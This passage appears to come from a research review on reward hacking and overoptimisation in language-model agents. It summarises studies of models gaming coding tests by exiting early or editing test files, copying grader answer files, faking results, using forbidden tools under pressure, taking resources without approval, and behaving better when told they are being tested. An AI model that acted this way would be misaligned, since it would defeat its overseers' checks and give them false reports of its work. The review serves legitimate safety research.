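The same pattern can appear without a separate reward model, in direct alignment methods, which train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model, and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also described how often the trained model's answers won. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so we can be more confident that the curve bends than about its exact shape.

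A proxy contains only as much information about true quality as its training data gave it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on what optimisation can gain in a simplified model where the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons in the training data, and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Allowing more optimisation raises the limit until K reaches ln(1 + 2pM). Beyond that point, the training data determine the limit, and more optimisation cannot raise it. This limit grows very slowly with more data. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only about 37%.

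Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of training data, M, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They had 8,192 answers to choose from for each of 128 prompts. The highest true score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of ln M, as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, this relationship accounted for 99.2% of the variation between training sets, but growth with ln M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%. They only selected or reweighted answers and did not train a language model against the proxies, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a model changes under training.

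Optimising an imperfect proxy harder can make the true score rise and then fall, but the score can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. For example, a reward model that rates every answer one point too high still ranks them correctly, so best-of-n does no harm at any n. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a similar example and summarises work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on the possible curves. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a good result at low pressure will turn bad at high pressure, or that a bad one will stay bad.

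True quality can also level off while the proxy score keeps rising. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found this in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* when they trained models from three families against two proxies and checked the results with two gold models. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in true quality.

The two proxies were about equally accurate, but training on them produced different faults. Neither included a fact check. One gave higher scores to confident, specific claims, and models trained on it learned to invent details in response to 97% to 100% of test questions about things that do not exist. The other gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent, and models trained on it learned to deflect factual questions in 67% to 98% of cases. This second proxy rewarded evasive answers, which an evaluator might mistake for restraint.

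In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of training on legal questions, true performance fell early. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 separate questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only four right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon, so a reader who judged them by how professional they looked would have thought the model had improved.

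### Retraining the proxy and auditing the model

Developers can collect new judgements during training and update the proxy, so that it learns about the answers the model now produces. Gao and colleagues calculated how much this should help if their formula for reinforcement learning held afresh after each update and the distances added up. Splitting a distance d into k equal stages would raise the final true score by

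β × d × ln k

With β = 0.25 and d = 2, going from one stage to two adds about 0.35, as does going from two to four or from four to eight. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining reward models slows overoptimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

The kind of feedback may matter as much as how often the developers update the proxy. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) compared a proxy that learned only to predict an expert model's numerical scores with one that also learned from the expert's written comments. The scores-only proxy was much less robust. Each update realigned it with the expert, but the model trained against it overoptimised it again within 200 steps.

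Audits during training can also hold a model back, at least up to the point where they take effect. Wang and colleagues report a first sign that models learn to stay just below the threshold of an audit that targets a particular behaviour. They detected it with a method from tax economics that looks for incomes bunched just below the level where a higher tax rate begins. A model that stops just short of a penalty may look like a satisficer with a standard of its own. If developers moved the threshold and the model's stopping point moved with it, that would suggest the audit had set the standard.

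### Small worlds with a hidden score

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) studies the same problem in agents that act step by step. It adapts AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017, so that language models can play them as text. In some of these games, the agent sees a reward, while a hidden score measures what the designer wanted.

In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track and earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction, but it can also earn reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a forbidden area, and the agent loses reward for taking it only when a supervisor is present. The prompts described the grid and the available moves but not the goal.

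Çağatan and Zhao tested finished models and also varied the training. They trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. They used GRPO, which has the model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the average for that group.

Before this training, the four models scored close to the minimum and showed no comparable gap between observed reward and hidden score. Afterwards, the models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters had learned to step back and forth in Boat Race, which earned each an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. The training produced the gap, but its earlier absence was not evidence of restraint, because models that could barely collect any reward had little chance to exploit it.

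Going back and forth may not even have earned more reward than racing properly. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the game, with an observed reward of about 24 and a hidden score of about 48. The trained models had found a rewarding trick early and never tried a full lap. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a failure of exploration, in which the models could interpret the grid well enough to go straight for the nearest reward, and training reinforced that behaviour before they found anything better. This is reward hacking without successful maximising, since more training against the score entrenched the first behaviour that earned reward.

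Several attempts to correct this failed:

- A method that gave credit for individual steps instead of whole attempts led to the same behaviour.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit in Absent Supervisor but didn't prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of its last two made no difference.
- A small reward for varied output left the exploits in place, and one ten times as large made the output incoherent.

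In Absent Supervisor, larger models did better on the hidden score. The two smallest models stayed near 0. With 7 billion parameters, two of three runs reached a hidden score of about 10, against an observed reward of about 25. With 14 billion, the hidden score was about 25 and the observed reward about 40. The gap is about 15 at both sizes by these rounded figures, although Çağatan and Zhao describe it as narrower at 14 billion. They had to stop the 14-billion-parameter runs in this game and in Boat Race before training had fully settled.

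Harder optimisation did not cause this damage when the reward matched the goal. In a game called Distributional Shift, the observed reward is also the measure of safety, and training improved that reward at every model size.

In one of the tests of finished models, Qwen3-235B-Thinking behaved safely by mistake. It played a game where a tile may switch the agent off, and got a high hidden score because it did not avoid the tile. Its written reasoning shows that it mistook the tile for an object to collect. A model that read the grid correctly might have gone around the tile, so greater capability could have removed the safe behaviour without any change in the model's goals.

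### Hacks learned while training on code

Language models also learn to program by reinforcement learning, with automated tests as the proxy. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat on such tests. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom describe that study and their attempt to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute.

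MacDiarmid and colleagues report that they taught the model about some hacks, either in its prompt or through earlier training on synthetic documents such as invented news articles and blog posts. They then trained it on coding tasks where the hacks worked. Models that learned to hack also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour elsewhere.

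Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS. Their coding tasks allowed three hacks. A program could return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, exit with a success signal before the tests finished, or add a file that changes how the tests run.

When the prompt described the hacks and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to hack in most training set-ups. The smaller Olmo model was trained with six different prompts, and it learned to hack soonest when the prompt asked for hacking and latest when the prompt forbade it. A weaker penalty for moving away from the original model also sped up hacking. In some long runs, a model learned to hack, lost nearly all its reward, and later learned to hack again more reliably. Testing such a model while its reward was low could have wrongly suggested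 that the problem had gone away.

The runs with synthetic documents show that a model can know about a hack without being inclined to use it. After training on the documents, the models mentioned the specific hacks in 25% to 30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. But they used the hacks very rarely when nothing in the prompt described or encouraged hacking. Reinforcement learning then made both Olmo models hack reliably, while neither GPT-OSS model learned to. The change in the Olmo models came mainly from optimisation pressure, since they already knew the hacks.

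The spread to other misbehaviour was much less consistent than the hacking. Golechha and colleagues compared the hacking models with models that had the same training but no working hacks. In a test of whether a model would frame a colleague, one of the Olmo models trained on documents did so in 65% of trials, while another run of the same model did so in 39%. Averaged over all the misalignment tests, the rates for the Olmo models in this setting were between 5.7% and 12.8%. Part of that may not have come from hacking, because in the larger model of each family the documents alone raised the rate before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found this effect.

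One possible remedy is inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable, so that it is less likely to associate hacking with being a bad agent. MacDiarmid and colleagues had clearer results with such prompts than Golechha and colleagues had in their replication, where the model misbehaved most in two of the tests after training with them. That model still hacked, whether the prompt requested hacks or merely allowed them.

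Golechha and colleagues also took a version of the larger Olmo model that had learned to hack and changed its prompt without training it further. Telling the model in various ways that it was in a test reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to behave well did. The effect was small, and they tried only this model and one that did not hack, so they are not confident in it. If the effect is real, a model that has drifted under training may still look mild to the people who test it.

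## Tests that add pressure or make honest work harder

Evaluators can change a trained model's situation without changing the model, for example by making the honest way to do a task longer, blocking it, or sending the model urgent messages. If the model then breaks rules it followed before, its earlier restraint depended on easier conditions. In recent tests, models broke rules more often when honest work became longer or impossible, but telling them that a task was critical made little difference.

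### How the Reward Hacking Benchmark works

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, all released in 2024 or 2025. Each model worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with a command line, a Python interpreter and 15 minutes per task. The instructions described the task and did not mention exploits or monitoring. The tasks belong to four families, each with six steps:

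- In the data pipeline family, the agent cleans raw records, trains a simple model on them and evaluates it.
- In log forensics, it looks for an anomaly in a large log, finds the cause and writes a script to fix it.
- In performance optimisation, it speeds up a slow program without breaking it.
- In multi-file reconstruction, it rebuilds a dataset from fragments and repairs the errors.

An agent can solve all the tasks honestly, but the tasks also allow shortcuts. One log task requires the agent to extract certain identifiers from 50 megabytes of text, which takes about eight tool calls (such as running a command). In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them in two calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a model. It read the script that checks submissions, saw that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with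 invented results.

Thaman scores correctness and exploits separately. A grader outside the sandbox recomputes the results, in some steps on data the agent has never seen. Thaman then applies fixed rules to the record of every command, file read and file change. These flag a run if it fits any of six categories, such as using leaked answers, altering the test or skipping required steps. The run in which o3 copied the identifiers counts as both correct and an exploit. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and disagreed with three of the flags. A check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits, although fixed rules can miss new ones.

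On the standard tasks, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In 72% of exploits by models that reveal their reasoning, the model explicitly justified the shortcut, typically as a sensible way to save time.

### When honest work takes twice as many steps

Each step also has a hard variant, with two to ten times as much data, less time and memory, and more hidden checks. The median honest solution to the hard variant takes 23 tool calls instead of 12. Thaman says the available shortcuts stay the same.

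| Model | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
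| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The average exploit rate doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%, and no model's rate fell. The models that already exploited most had the largest increases in percentage points, but the models with low rates had larger relative increases. DeepSeek-V3's rate grew by a factor of 6.5, compared with 1.7 for o3. A test with easy tasks would therefore have understated the problem most, in relative terms, for the models with the lowest rates.

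One explanation is that models cheat only when a shortcut saves enough work. Suppose a shortcut saves 10 tool calls on a standard task and 21 on a hard one. An agent that would cheat to save 15 calls but not 10 is honest on the first task and cheats on the second. Another agent might cheat only to save at least 40 calls, and a third might never cheat. All three have an exploit rate of zero on standard tasks.

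A satisficer could show the same rise without weighing costs at all, because more of its honest attempts will fail on a hard task.

The pattern across the 13 models is much better supported than any single result. If each rate had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all 13 rising would have been about 1 in 8,000. But the rises from zero for the two Claude models are not statistically significant on their own. Runs cost between $5 and $50, so Thaman gave each model only ten instances per family. The smallest rates are also hard to reconcile with this sample. Ten instances of six steps make 60 observations, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%, but the paper lists 0.4% for DeepSeek-V3 on data pipelines. It is safer to read such figures as "very low" than as exact rates.

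The hard variants also change several things at once. An agent has more to do and less time, and the shorter time is a form of situational pressure. The variants also contain more decoys, which Thaman elsewhere lists among the material that an agent could misuse, so the shortcuts may not have stayed quite as constant as intended.

### Longer chains of tasks

Thaman also linked the steps into chains of up to seven, with each step needing the previous step's results. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps and moderately higher for three or four. They jumped to an average of 8.1% at five steps, then levelled off.

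Thaman attributes the jump to how the tasks are built. In every family, the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data hidden from the agent. Until then, the agent can check its own work, for example by counting records. From the fifth step on, it must submit its work without knowing whether it will pass. A satisficer then can't tell whether it has reached its aspiration level.

Longer chains also give an agent more chances to cheat, but a constant risk at every step would make the rate climb steadily instead of jumping and levelling off. The data are thin, though, because each model completed only five chains of each length. That makes 65 five-step chains in total, and 8.1% of them is about five.

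### Different training and fewer shortcuts

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training. V3 then learned mainly by imitating example answers, whereas R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. On identical tasks, V3's exploit rate was 0.6% and R1-Zero's was 13.9%, and the gap was at least 11 percentage points in every family.

This fits the experiments in which optimising a score taught models to exploit it, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is the cause. The two models differ in all their training after the initial stage, and V3 may have picked up habits from its training examples that R1-Zero never learned. Thaman finds a difference in the same direction at the other three companies, such as 0.9% for GPT-4o and 11.8% for o3, but those models differ in even more ways.

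Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit by protecting the grading files, removing leftover material, varying the intermediate outputs and verifying each step. Together, these measures cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, averaged over all models and tasks. Protecting the grading files was the most effective single measure, but on its own it lowered the rate only to 3.8%, so the four measures mostly blocked different exploits.

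The success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% before hardening to 82.8% after. This suggests that at least some agents had cheated on work they could have done honestly. For example, the agent that copied the identifiers solved the same task properly once the file of answers was gone. But other agents had faked results that would have failed the hidden checks anyway, so we can't determine from the success rates alone how often agents cheated on work they could have done. Hardening also removes opportunities to cheat without changing the model's inclination to do so, so a model with a low exploit rate in a well-protected test could still cheat in a workplace where it can find the answers.

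### A safe tool that never works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) blocked the honest route completely. It tested 12 models on 979 scenarios about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (such as an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources). In each scenario, the agent has a task and two simulated tools that are both supposed to complete it. The instructions forbid one tool and describe the harm it would do. The other tool is safe but always returns an error, with a notice that the fault lies in the system behind it and not in the agent's request, so the agent can complete the task only by using the harmful tool.

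The researchers then send up to 12 messages of increasing urgency. There are six kinds of pressure:

- a deadline that gets closer
- financial losses
- shrinking resources
- threats to the agent's own operation
- offers of power
- signs that nobody is watching

In the deadline messages, for example, the time left shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour. The first messages are automated notices, and later ones come from increasingly senior people, up to executives. The agent has up to 12 turns at each level, and the run ends when it uses the harmful tool or no messages remain. A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it uses the harmful tool at any point, averaged over the four subject areas.

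| Model | No pressure | Up to the highest pressure | Same, with a harmless tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

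OpenAI's o3 had the lowest score both with and without pressure. Qwen 3 8B had the highest score without pressure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest with it. Behaviour without pressure was a poor guide to behaviour under it. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash looked almost equally safe without pressure, but under pressure Gemini 2.0 Flash's score was more than six times as high as Claude Sonnet 4's. General ability, measured by ratings from a public leaderboard, was also a poor guide, with a correlation of about 0.10 with the scores under pressure.

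For the last column, the researchers gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name without changing its function or the warnings. The score for o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Some models evidently relied more on an alarming name than on the description of what the tool did. When asked, they correctly identified the tool as forbidden in more than 99% of cases, so they had not missed the rule. Restraint that depends on a name is fragile because developers seldom give dangerous functions alarming names.

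### Pressure or repetition?

The scores under pressure come from longer runs than the scores without it. An agent that refuses the harmful tool at first has to refuse it again after each of the 12 messages, while the safe tool keeps failing. Even if the messages had no effect, the extra chances to use the harmful tool would raise the score.

GPT-4o used the harmful tool in 4.7% of scenarios without pressure. If it had run the same risk at all 13 levels, whatever the messages said, it would have used the tool in

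1 − 0.953^13 ≈ 46.5%

of scenarios. Its actual score was 46.1%, so repetition alone could account for the whole rise. The same calculation for Gemini 2.0 Flash gives 38.7%, which is only half its actual score. For Claude Sonnet 4 it gives 37.9%, three times its actual score. Claude may have become steadier as the run went on, or its failures may have come from a small group of scenarios that tempted it from the start.

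The timing of the failures is some evidence that the messages mattered. More than 90% of GPT-4o's harmful calls came immediately after a new message. But GPT-4o gave up at about half the levels, and each new message told it to try again, which could also explain the timing. An evaluator could separate the effect of pressure from the effect of being told to try again by sending another group of agents 12 neutral reminders.

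### A satisficer with no acceptable option

Even the runs without pressure are unusual, because the safe tool fails in them. A satisficer that would settle for a finished task stays below its aspiration level for the whole run, so it keeps searching just as a maximiser would.

The agent's next step depends on whether its standard includes the rule. If only a permitted solution counts as good enough, using the harmful tool does not help the agent meet its standard. It can keep trying the safe tool, or lower its standard and report that the task is impossible. If the rule is only a preference among ways of finishing, the agent will drop it once the permitted ways have failed. Sehwag and colleagues therefore measure how well a constraint holds when it keeps a model from reaching its goal. Their results are good evidence that many models' constraints weaken in this situation.

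Their results can't show whether the same models would settle for a good-enough result, because no outcome in a scenario is better than finishing the task, and the scenario ends once the agent uses the harmful tool. An evaluator could test this by having the safe tool produce an acceptable result and the harmful tool a better one, then checking whether the agent switches to the harmful tool.

### Blocking the route and raising the stakes

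Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, changed one condition at a time to separate a blocked route from high stakes, which often occur together in real work. They gave ten models seven office tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on too small a budget. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules normally forbid. Each model did each task three times per condition, for a total of 210 runs per condition.

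| Change | Compared with | Change in use of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Official route blocked | Ordinary version | +15.7 points |
| Shortcut permitted | Ordinary version | +6.2 points |
| Rule made vague | Ordinary version | +4.8 points |
| Task described as critical | Ordinary version | 0.0 points |
| Existential framing added | Task described as critical | −0.5 points |
| Shortcut made useless | Shortcut permitted | −7.6 points |

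Agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 ordinary runs and in 37 of 210 when the official route was blocked. Describing the task as critical left the number at 4. If the runs are independent, that difference of zero has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points either way, so higher stakes could have doubled the rate without the researchers noticing. They would have noticed an effect as large as that of blocking the official route.

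The agents mostly turned to the shortcut after something else had failed. The researchers found a clear link to the task in 83 of the 86 runs with a shortcut, and in 74 of these the agent had tried the official procedure first. Simon described the same persistence in choosers who find nothing satisfactory. Agents took a permitted shortcut less often when it was no longer useful, so they were not simply drawn to whatever the rules allowed.

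Models behaved very differently in the same situation. In the budget task with the official route blocked, GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short after making the permitted savings, and it took the credits from another team without approval. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.6 took a shortcut in any of its 168 runs, while two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of all shortcut cases. The average effect of blocking the route is therefore a poor guide to how any particular model behaves.

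In a follow-up, the researchers repeated the blocked condition with the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When the researchers added an official way to report the obstacle, the number fell to 4 of 18, and a reminder of the policy had the same effect. The samples are small, but the results suggest that some of the rule-breaking happened because the agent had no acceptable way to stop. An agent set on finishing the task by any means would have had no reason to use the reporting procedure.

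### Changing the size of the reward or harm

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) also finds little effect when only the wording of an incentive changes. It varies incentive and difficulty separately across six tasks in which a model could manipulate others. In five of the tasks, stronger incentives consist only of stronger language, and the researchers report no effect from it. The sixth is a bargaining game in which a penalty changes the agent's actual pay-offs.

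Stronger language may not work as an incentive, but other evidence suggests that models do take some stated consequences into account. In an experiment from *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), models wrote texts such as essays and grant abstracts for a competition. When good work would benefit a harmful cause, their texts won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts from a version without any cause, where 50% would mean equal quality. This figure excludes outright refusals.

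The effect was largest for grant abstracts, where the win rate was 29.9%. For reports on technical incidents, the win rate was 46.9%, too close to 50% to establish a difference. An evaluator who overlooked the harmful cause could easily mistake the weaker texts for satisficing. The models could write better texts, as they did in the other version, but they put less effort into work whose success would do harm.

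Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, varied the size of the harm. Their agents faced a simulated dilemma with three acceptable and three harmful tools, one of each kind being final. The agents ended 70.3% of runs with the harmful action when the consequences were life-threatening or involved major losses, compared with 88.2% when the consequences were only minor fines.

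Higher stakes made these agents more careful, as we would expect if they weigh the harm of breaking a rule against the benefit of finishing the task. Good behaviour in a high-stakes test may therefore poorly predict behaviour in everyday work, where each violation does little damage. Telling the agent that it would be held responsible also lowered the share, from 70.3% to 57.6%, while placing responsibility on the user raised it to 76.9%.

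The high rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because a language model generated the 16 scenarios, a second step rewrote them until the conflict was sharp enough, and the standard set-up left out ethical guidance to provoke misbehaviour. A threat to someone's life may also resemble a model's safety training, or a test, more closely than a fine does. Some of the difference could come from that resemblance rather than from any weighing of harm.

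Raising the stakes can give an agent more reason to break a rule, if the reward for success grows, or less, if the harm from breaking it grows. Suppose an agent values finishing a task at 10 and weighs the harm from a shortcut at 12, so it stays honest. If only the reward doubles, it takes the shortcut, but if both double, it stays honest. Many serious tasks raise both, as when an agent can restore a hospital's computer system quickly by switching off its security. An evaluator who describes such a task as critical may therefore see no change in behaviour, even in a maximiser.

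To vary the reward alone, evaluators would need rewards that matter to the model, and *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes a way to look for them. The model chooses between a guaranteed number of tokens (a made-up currency) and a gamble for more. In some versions, it is told that the final number of tokens decides how many extra processor cores the recipient gets, how strongly developers steer the recipient towards helpful behaviour, or how much money a person receives, at $10 per token. The options stay the same, so the task gets no harder. The test measures attitudes to risk, not rule-breaking, but evaluators could use a reward that shifted the model's choices to raise the stakes in a task with a shortcut.

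## Long runs and competition

An agent that settles for a good-enough result at step ten may no longer do so at step one hundred, even if its task has not changed. Most tests are too short to show this. Thaman found a jump in exploit rates in longer chains of tasks, but it probably came from how the grader works. Competition may also end satisficing, because a rival can take away the easy results that used to meet the agent's standard, and developers may replace the agent with a system that wins more often.

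### Holding a target for a hundred steps

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025, revised February 2026) tested whether two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, can hold a quantity at a target without overshooting. Each model ran ten times in each of four simulations, with 100 steps per run. At every step, the model saw the whole history and replied with one or two whole numbers.

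In the simplest simulation, the model has to keep a single level close to a target. The level moves up or down at random, and the model can raise it but not lower it. Each unit the model adds earns one point. When the level is more than 10 units from the target, the model loses ten points for every unit of distance. Staying near the target therefore also gives the best score, and both models mostly stayed near it.

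Another simulation has two independent levels, each with a target of 100. Here both models sometimes drove one level far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well until step 42, when it began to add too much to level B:

| Step | Added to A | Added to B | A's distance from target | B's distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0 | 3 | +4 | +1 |
| 42 | 0 | 4 | +1 | +8 |
| 47 | 0 | 5 | +9 | +20 |
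| 51 | 0 | 8 | +1 | +37 |
| 91 | 0 | 10 | +1 | +210 |
| 100 | 6 | 3 | +5 | +227 |

At step 100, the model earned three points for what it added to B and lost 2,270 because B was far above its target. It had received such penalties for dozens of steps. Adding nothing would have let B fall slowly, since the random changes are negative on average. In another run, GPT-4o mini increased its additions to B in increments of five, up to 325 in a single step, and B ended 10,978 above its target.

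Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no overall failure rate. They report that some runs went well throughout and that many went well for tens of steps before failing, but they chose the runs in their tables to illustrate the failures. Readers would have to work out from the published logs how often a typical model drifted.

In the third simulation, the model divides up to ten units per step between two totals. Each additional unit is worth less than the one before, and an imbalance between the totals lowers the score. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the first total from step 11 to the end. At the last step, those units earned about 0.9 points but would have earned about 6.3 in the second total. Telling the models to balance the totals helped, but some runs still failed.

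In the fourth simulation, the model harvests a resource that regrows faster when more of it is left. GPT-4o mini fell into a cycle of taking two, three and four units in turn, and kept to it even after the resource had reached its maximum of 20. It could have taken five units at every step without reducing the stock. An evaluator who saw only the modest harvest might call the model a satisficer, but the fixed cycle suggests that it was repeating a pattern rather than aiming for a harvest that was good enough. Claude 3.5 Haiku made the opposite mistake and harvested so much that the resource regrew more slowly.

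### Runaway optimisation or repetition?

The models were not maximising the reward they saw, although the paper's title likens their failures to those of a runaway optimiser. To maximise the points on offer, they would have had to stop adding to B. Pihlakas and Kuriakose discuss four possible explanations, but their experiments do not distinguish between them.

Self-imitation seems the most plausible explanation. On this account, the model increasingly continues the pattern of its own recent answers and relies less on the current state. That would explain both the harmless harvesting cycle and the runaway levels, since a series such as 20, 25, 30, 35 is easy to continue. It does not explain why the pattern starts to climb.

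Models might also fall back on a habit of increasing whatever earns reward. That would explain the runaway levels but not the unused harvest. Or training may have taught them to add separate rewards, so that a gain in one makes up for a loss in another. This doesn't explain the run in the table, because the penalty for B was hundreds of times larger than the gain, and a simple sum would have favoured stopping. The last suggestion is that long, repetitive sessions push a model's internal state towards more erratic behaviour.

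The models do not need the history to do these tasks, so a researcher could show them only the current levels at each step and see whether the drift disappears. A study of simulated investment funds made a similar comparison.

### Stopping after an intermediate goal

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues had four models from 2024 manage a simulated fund. The instructions gave the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Some shares suited this goal, and the others suited a competing goal, such as profit. The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with an undisturbed one. If the agent spent 80% of its budget on suitable shares when undisturbed and 60% in the test, its drift score was 0.2. They averaged the scores over 20 runs.

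In one experiment, the agent received news of successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders for 30 simulated quarters. No message told it to change its goal. When the instructions only stated the goal, every model drifted, with drift scores of 0.25 to 0.37 if the goal was low emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 if it was profit. When the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other, the models drifted little.

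Some of the drift under the weaker instructions may have been reasonable. An agent whose goal is profit has not clearly gone wrong if it also responds to complaints about emissions. The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm, which developers train models to value.

Another experiment comes closer to testing satisficing because it gives the agent an explicit stopping point. The agent must first pursue profit as a means to its main goal, for example until the fund is worth more than $5 billion. It must then return to reducing emissions and sell its high-emission shares. The simulation reached the stopping point after 2 to 64 quarters, whatever the agent did, and the researchers observed the next ten quarters.

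Drift increased with the time the models had spent pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, even without messages encouraging it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much steadier. Its purchases never drifted from the main goal in 240 runs, but after 64 quarters, with stakeholders pressing for profit, it failed to sell many of the old shares and scored 0.72 for drift through inaction. The other models also drifted more by keeping old shares than by buying unsuitable new ones.

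To find the cause, Arike and colleagues altered what the agent had in its history:

- They replaced the profit phase with one long message of the same length that repeated a single token. Nearly all the scores were much lower, so length alone was not the main cause.
- They kept the users' messages but replaced the agent's own replies with a meaningless sentence. Drift rose with the number of such replies.
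- They deleted the history but left the agent its shares. Drift no longer rose with the length of the profit phase, so the growing number of shares was not the cause either.
- They had GPT-4o mini continue histories that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written, and the reverse. GPT-4o mini drifted less than with its own histories and Claude drifted more, although most of these differences were not statistically significant.

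Together these results point to the agent's own past behaviour as the cause, much like the self-imitation explanation for the runaway levels. Arike and colleagues call the evidence from the meaningless replies only suggestive. If this explanation is right, a long run can make an agent less likely to keep to a stopping point even if the stakes don't rise, because it has more examples of itself carrying on.

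Both studies used models that are now two years old. An earlier version of one study, Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025), advises against using its test to compare future models because the test was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A current model might do well on all of these tasks and still drift in work that lasts for days.

### What follows a first hack

An agent's history can also include a successful hack. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, using text games where the agent can browse a simulated file system. They planted hacks there, such as a file with the solution or a mistake in the game's code, and a program recorded each use. This detects hacks more reliably than having people or a language model judge each run, although an agent may also open a file out of curiosity.

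In one experiment, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 series of ten games of Wordle, in which the player guesses a five-letter word. The models remembered earlier games in the series, and a hidden file contained the answer. They often played several games before they first read the file, and then almost always read it again in later games. Two other models, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, never used the file in this set-up.

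Roth and colleagues call hacking addictive, but this comparison doesn't show that the first hack made later ones more likely. Suppose an agent finds the file in half of all series and always uses it from then on, but never finds it in the other half. Its hack rate would be 100% after a first hack, because it would then know where the file was, and much lower overall, even though its willingness to hack never changed.

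Learning where the file is also reduces the effort of searching. In a separate experiment, the researchers hid the solution in deeper folders and finally encrypted it, and hack rates fell as it became harder to reach. An agent that weighs effort against reward would therefore have more reason to use the file in the second game than in the first. To isolate the effect of having hacked before, an evaluator could tell two groups of agents where the file is and give only one group a record of having already used it.

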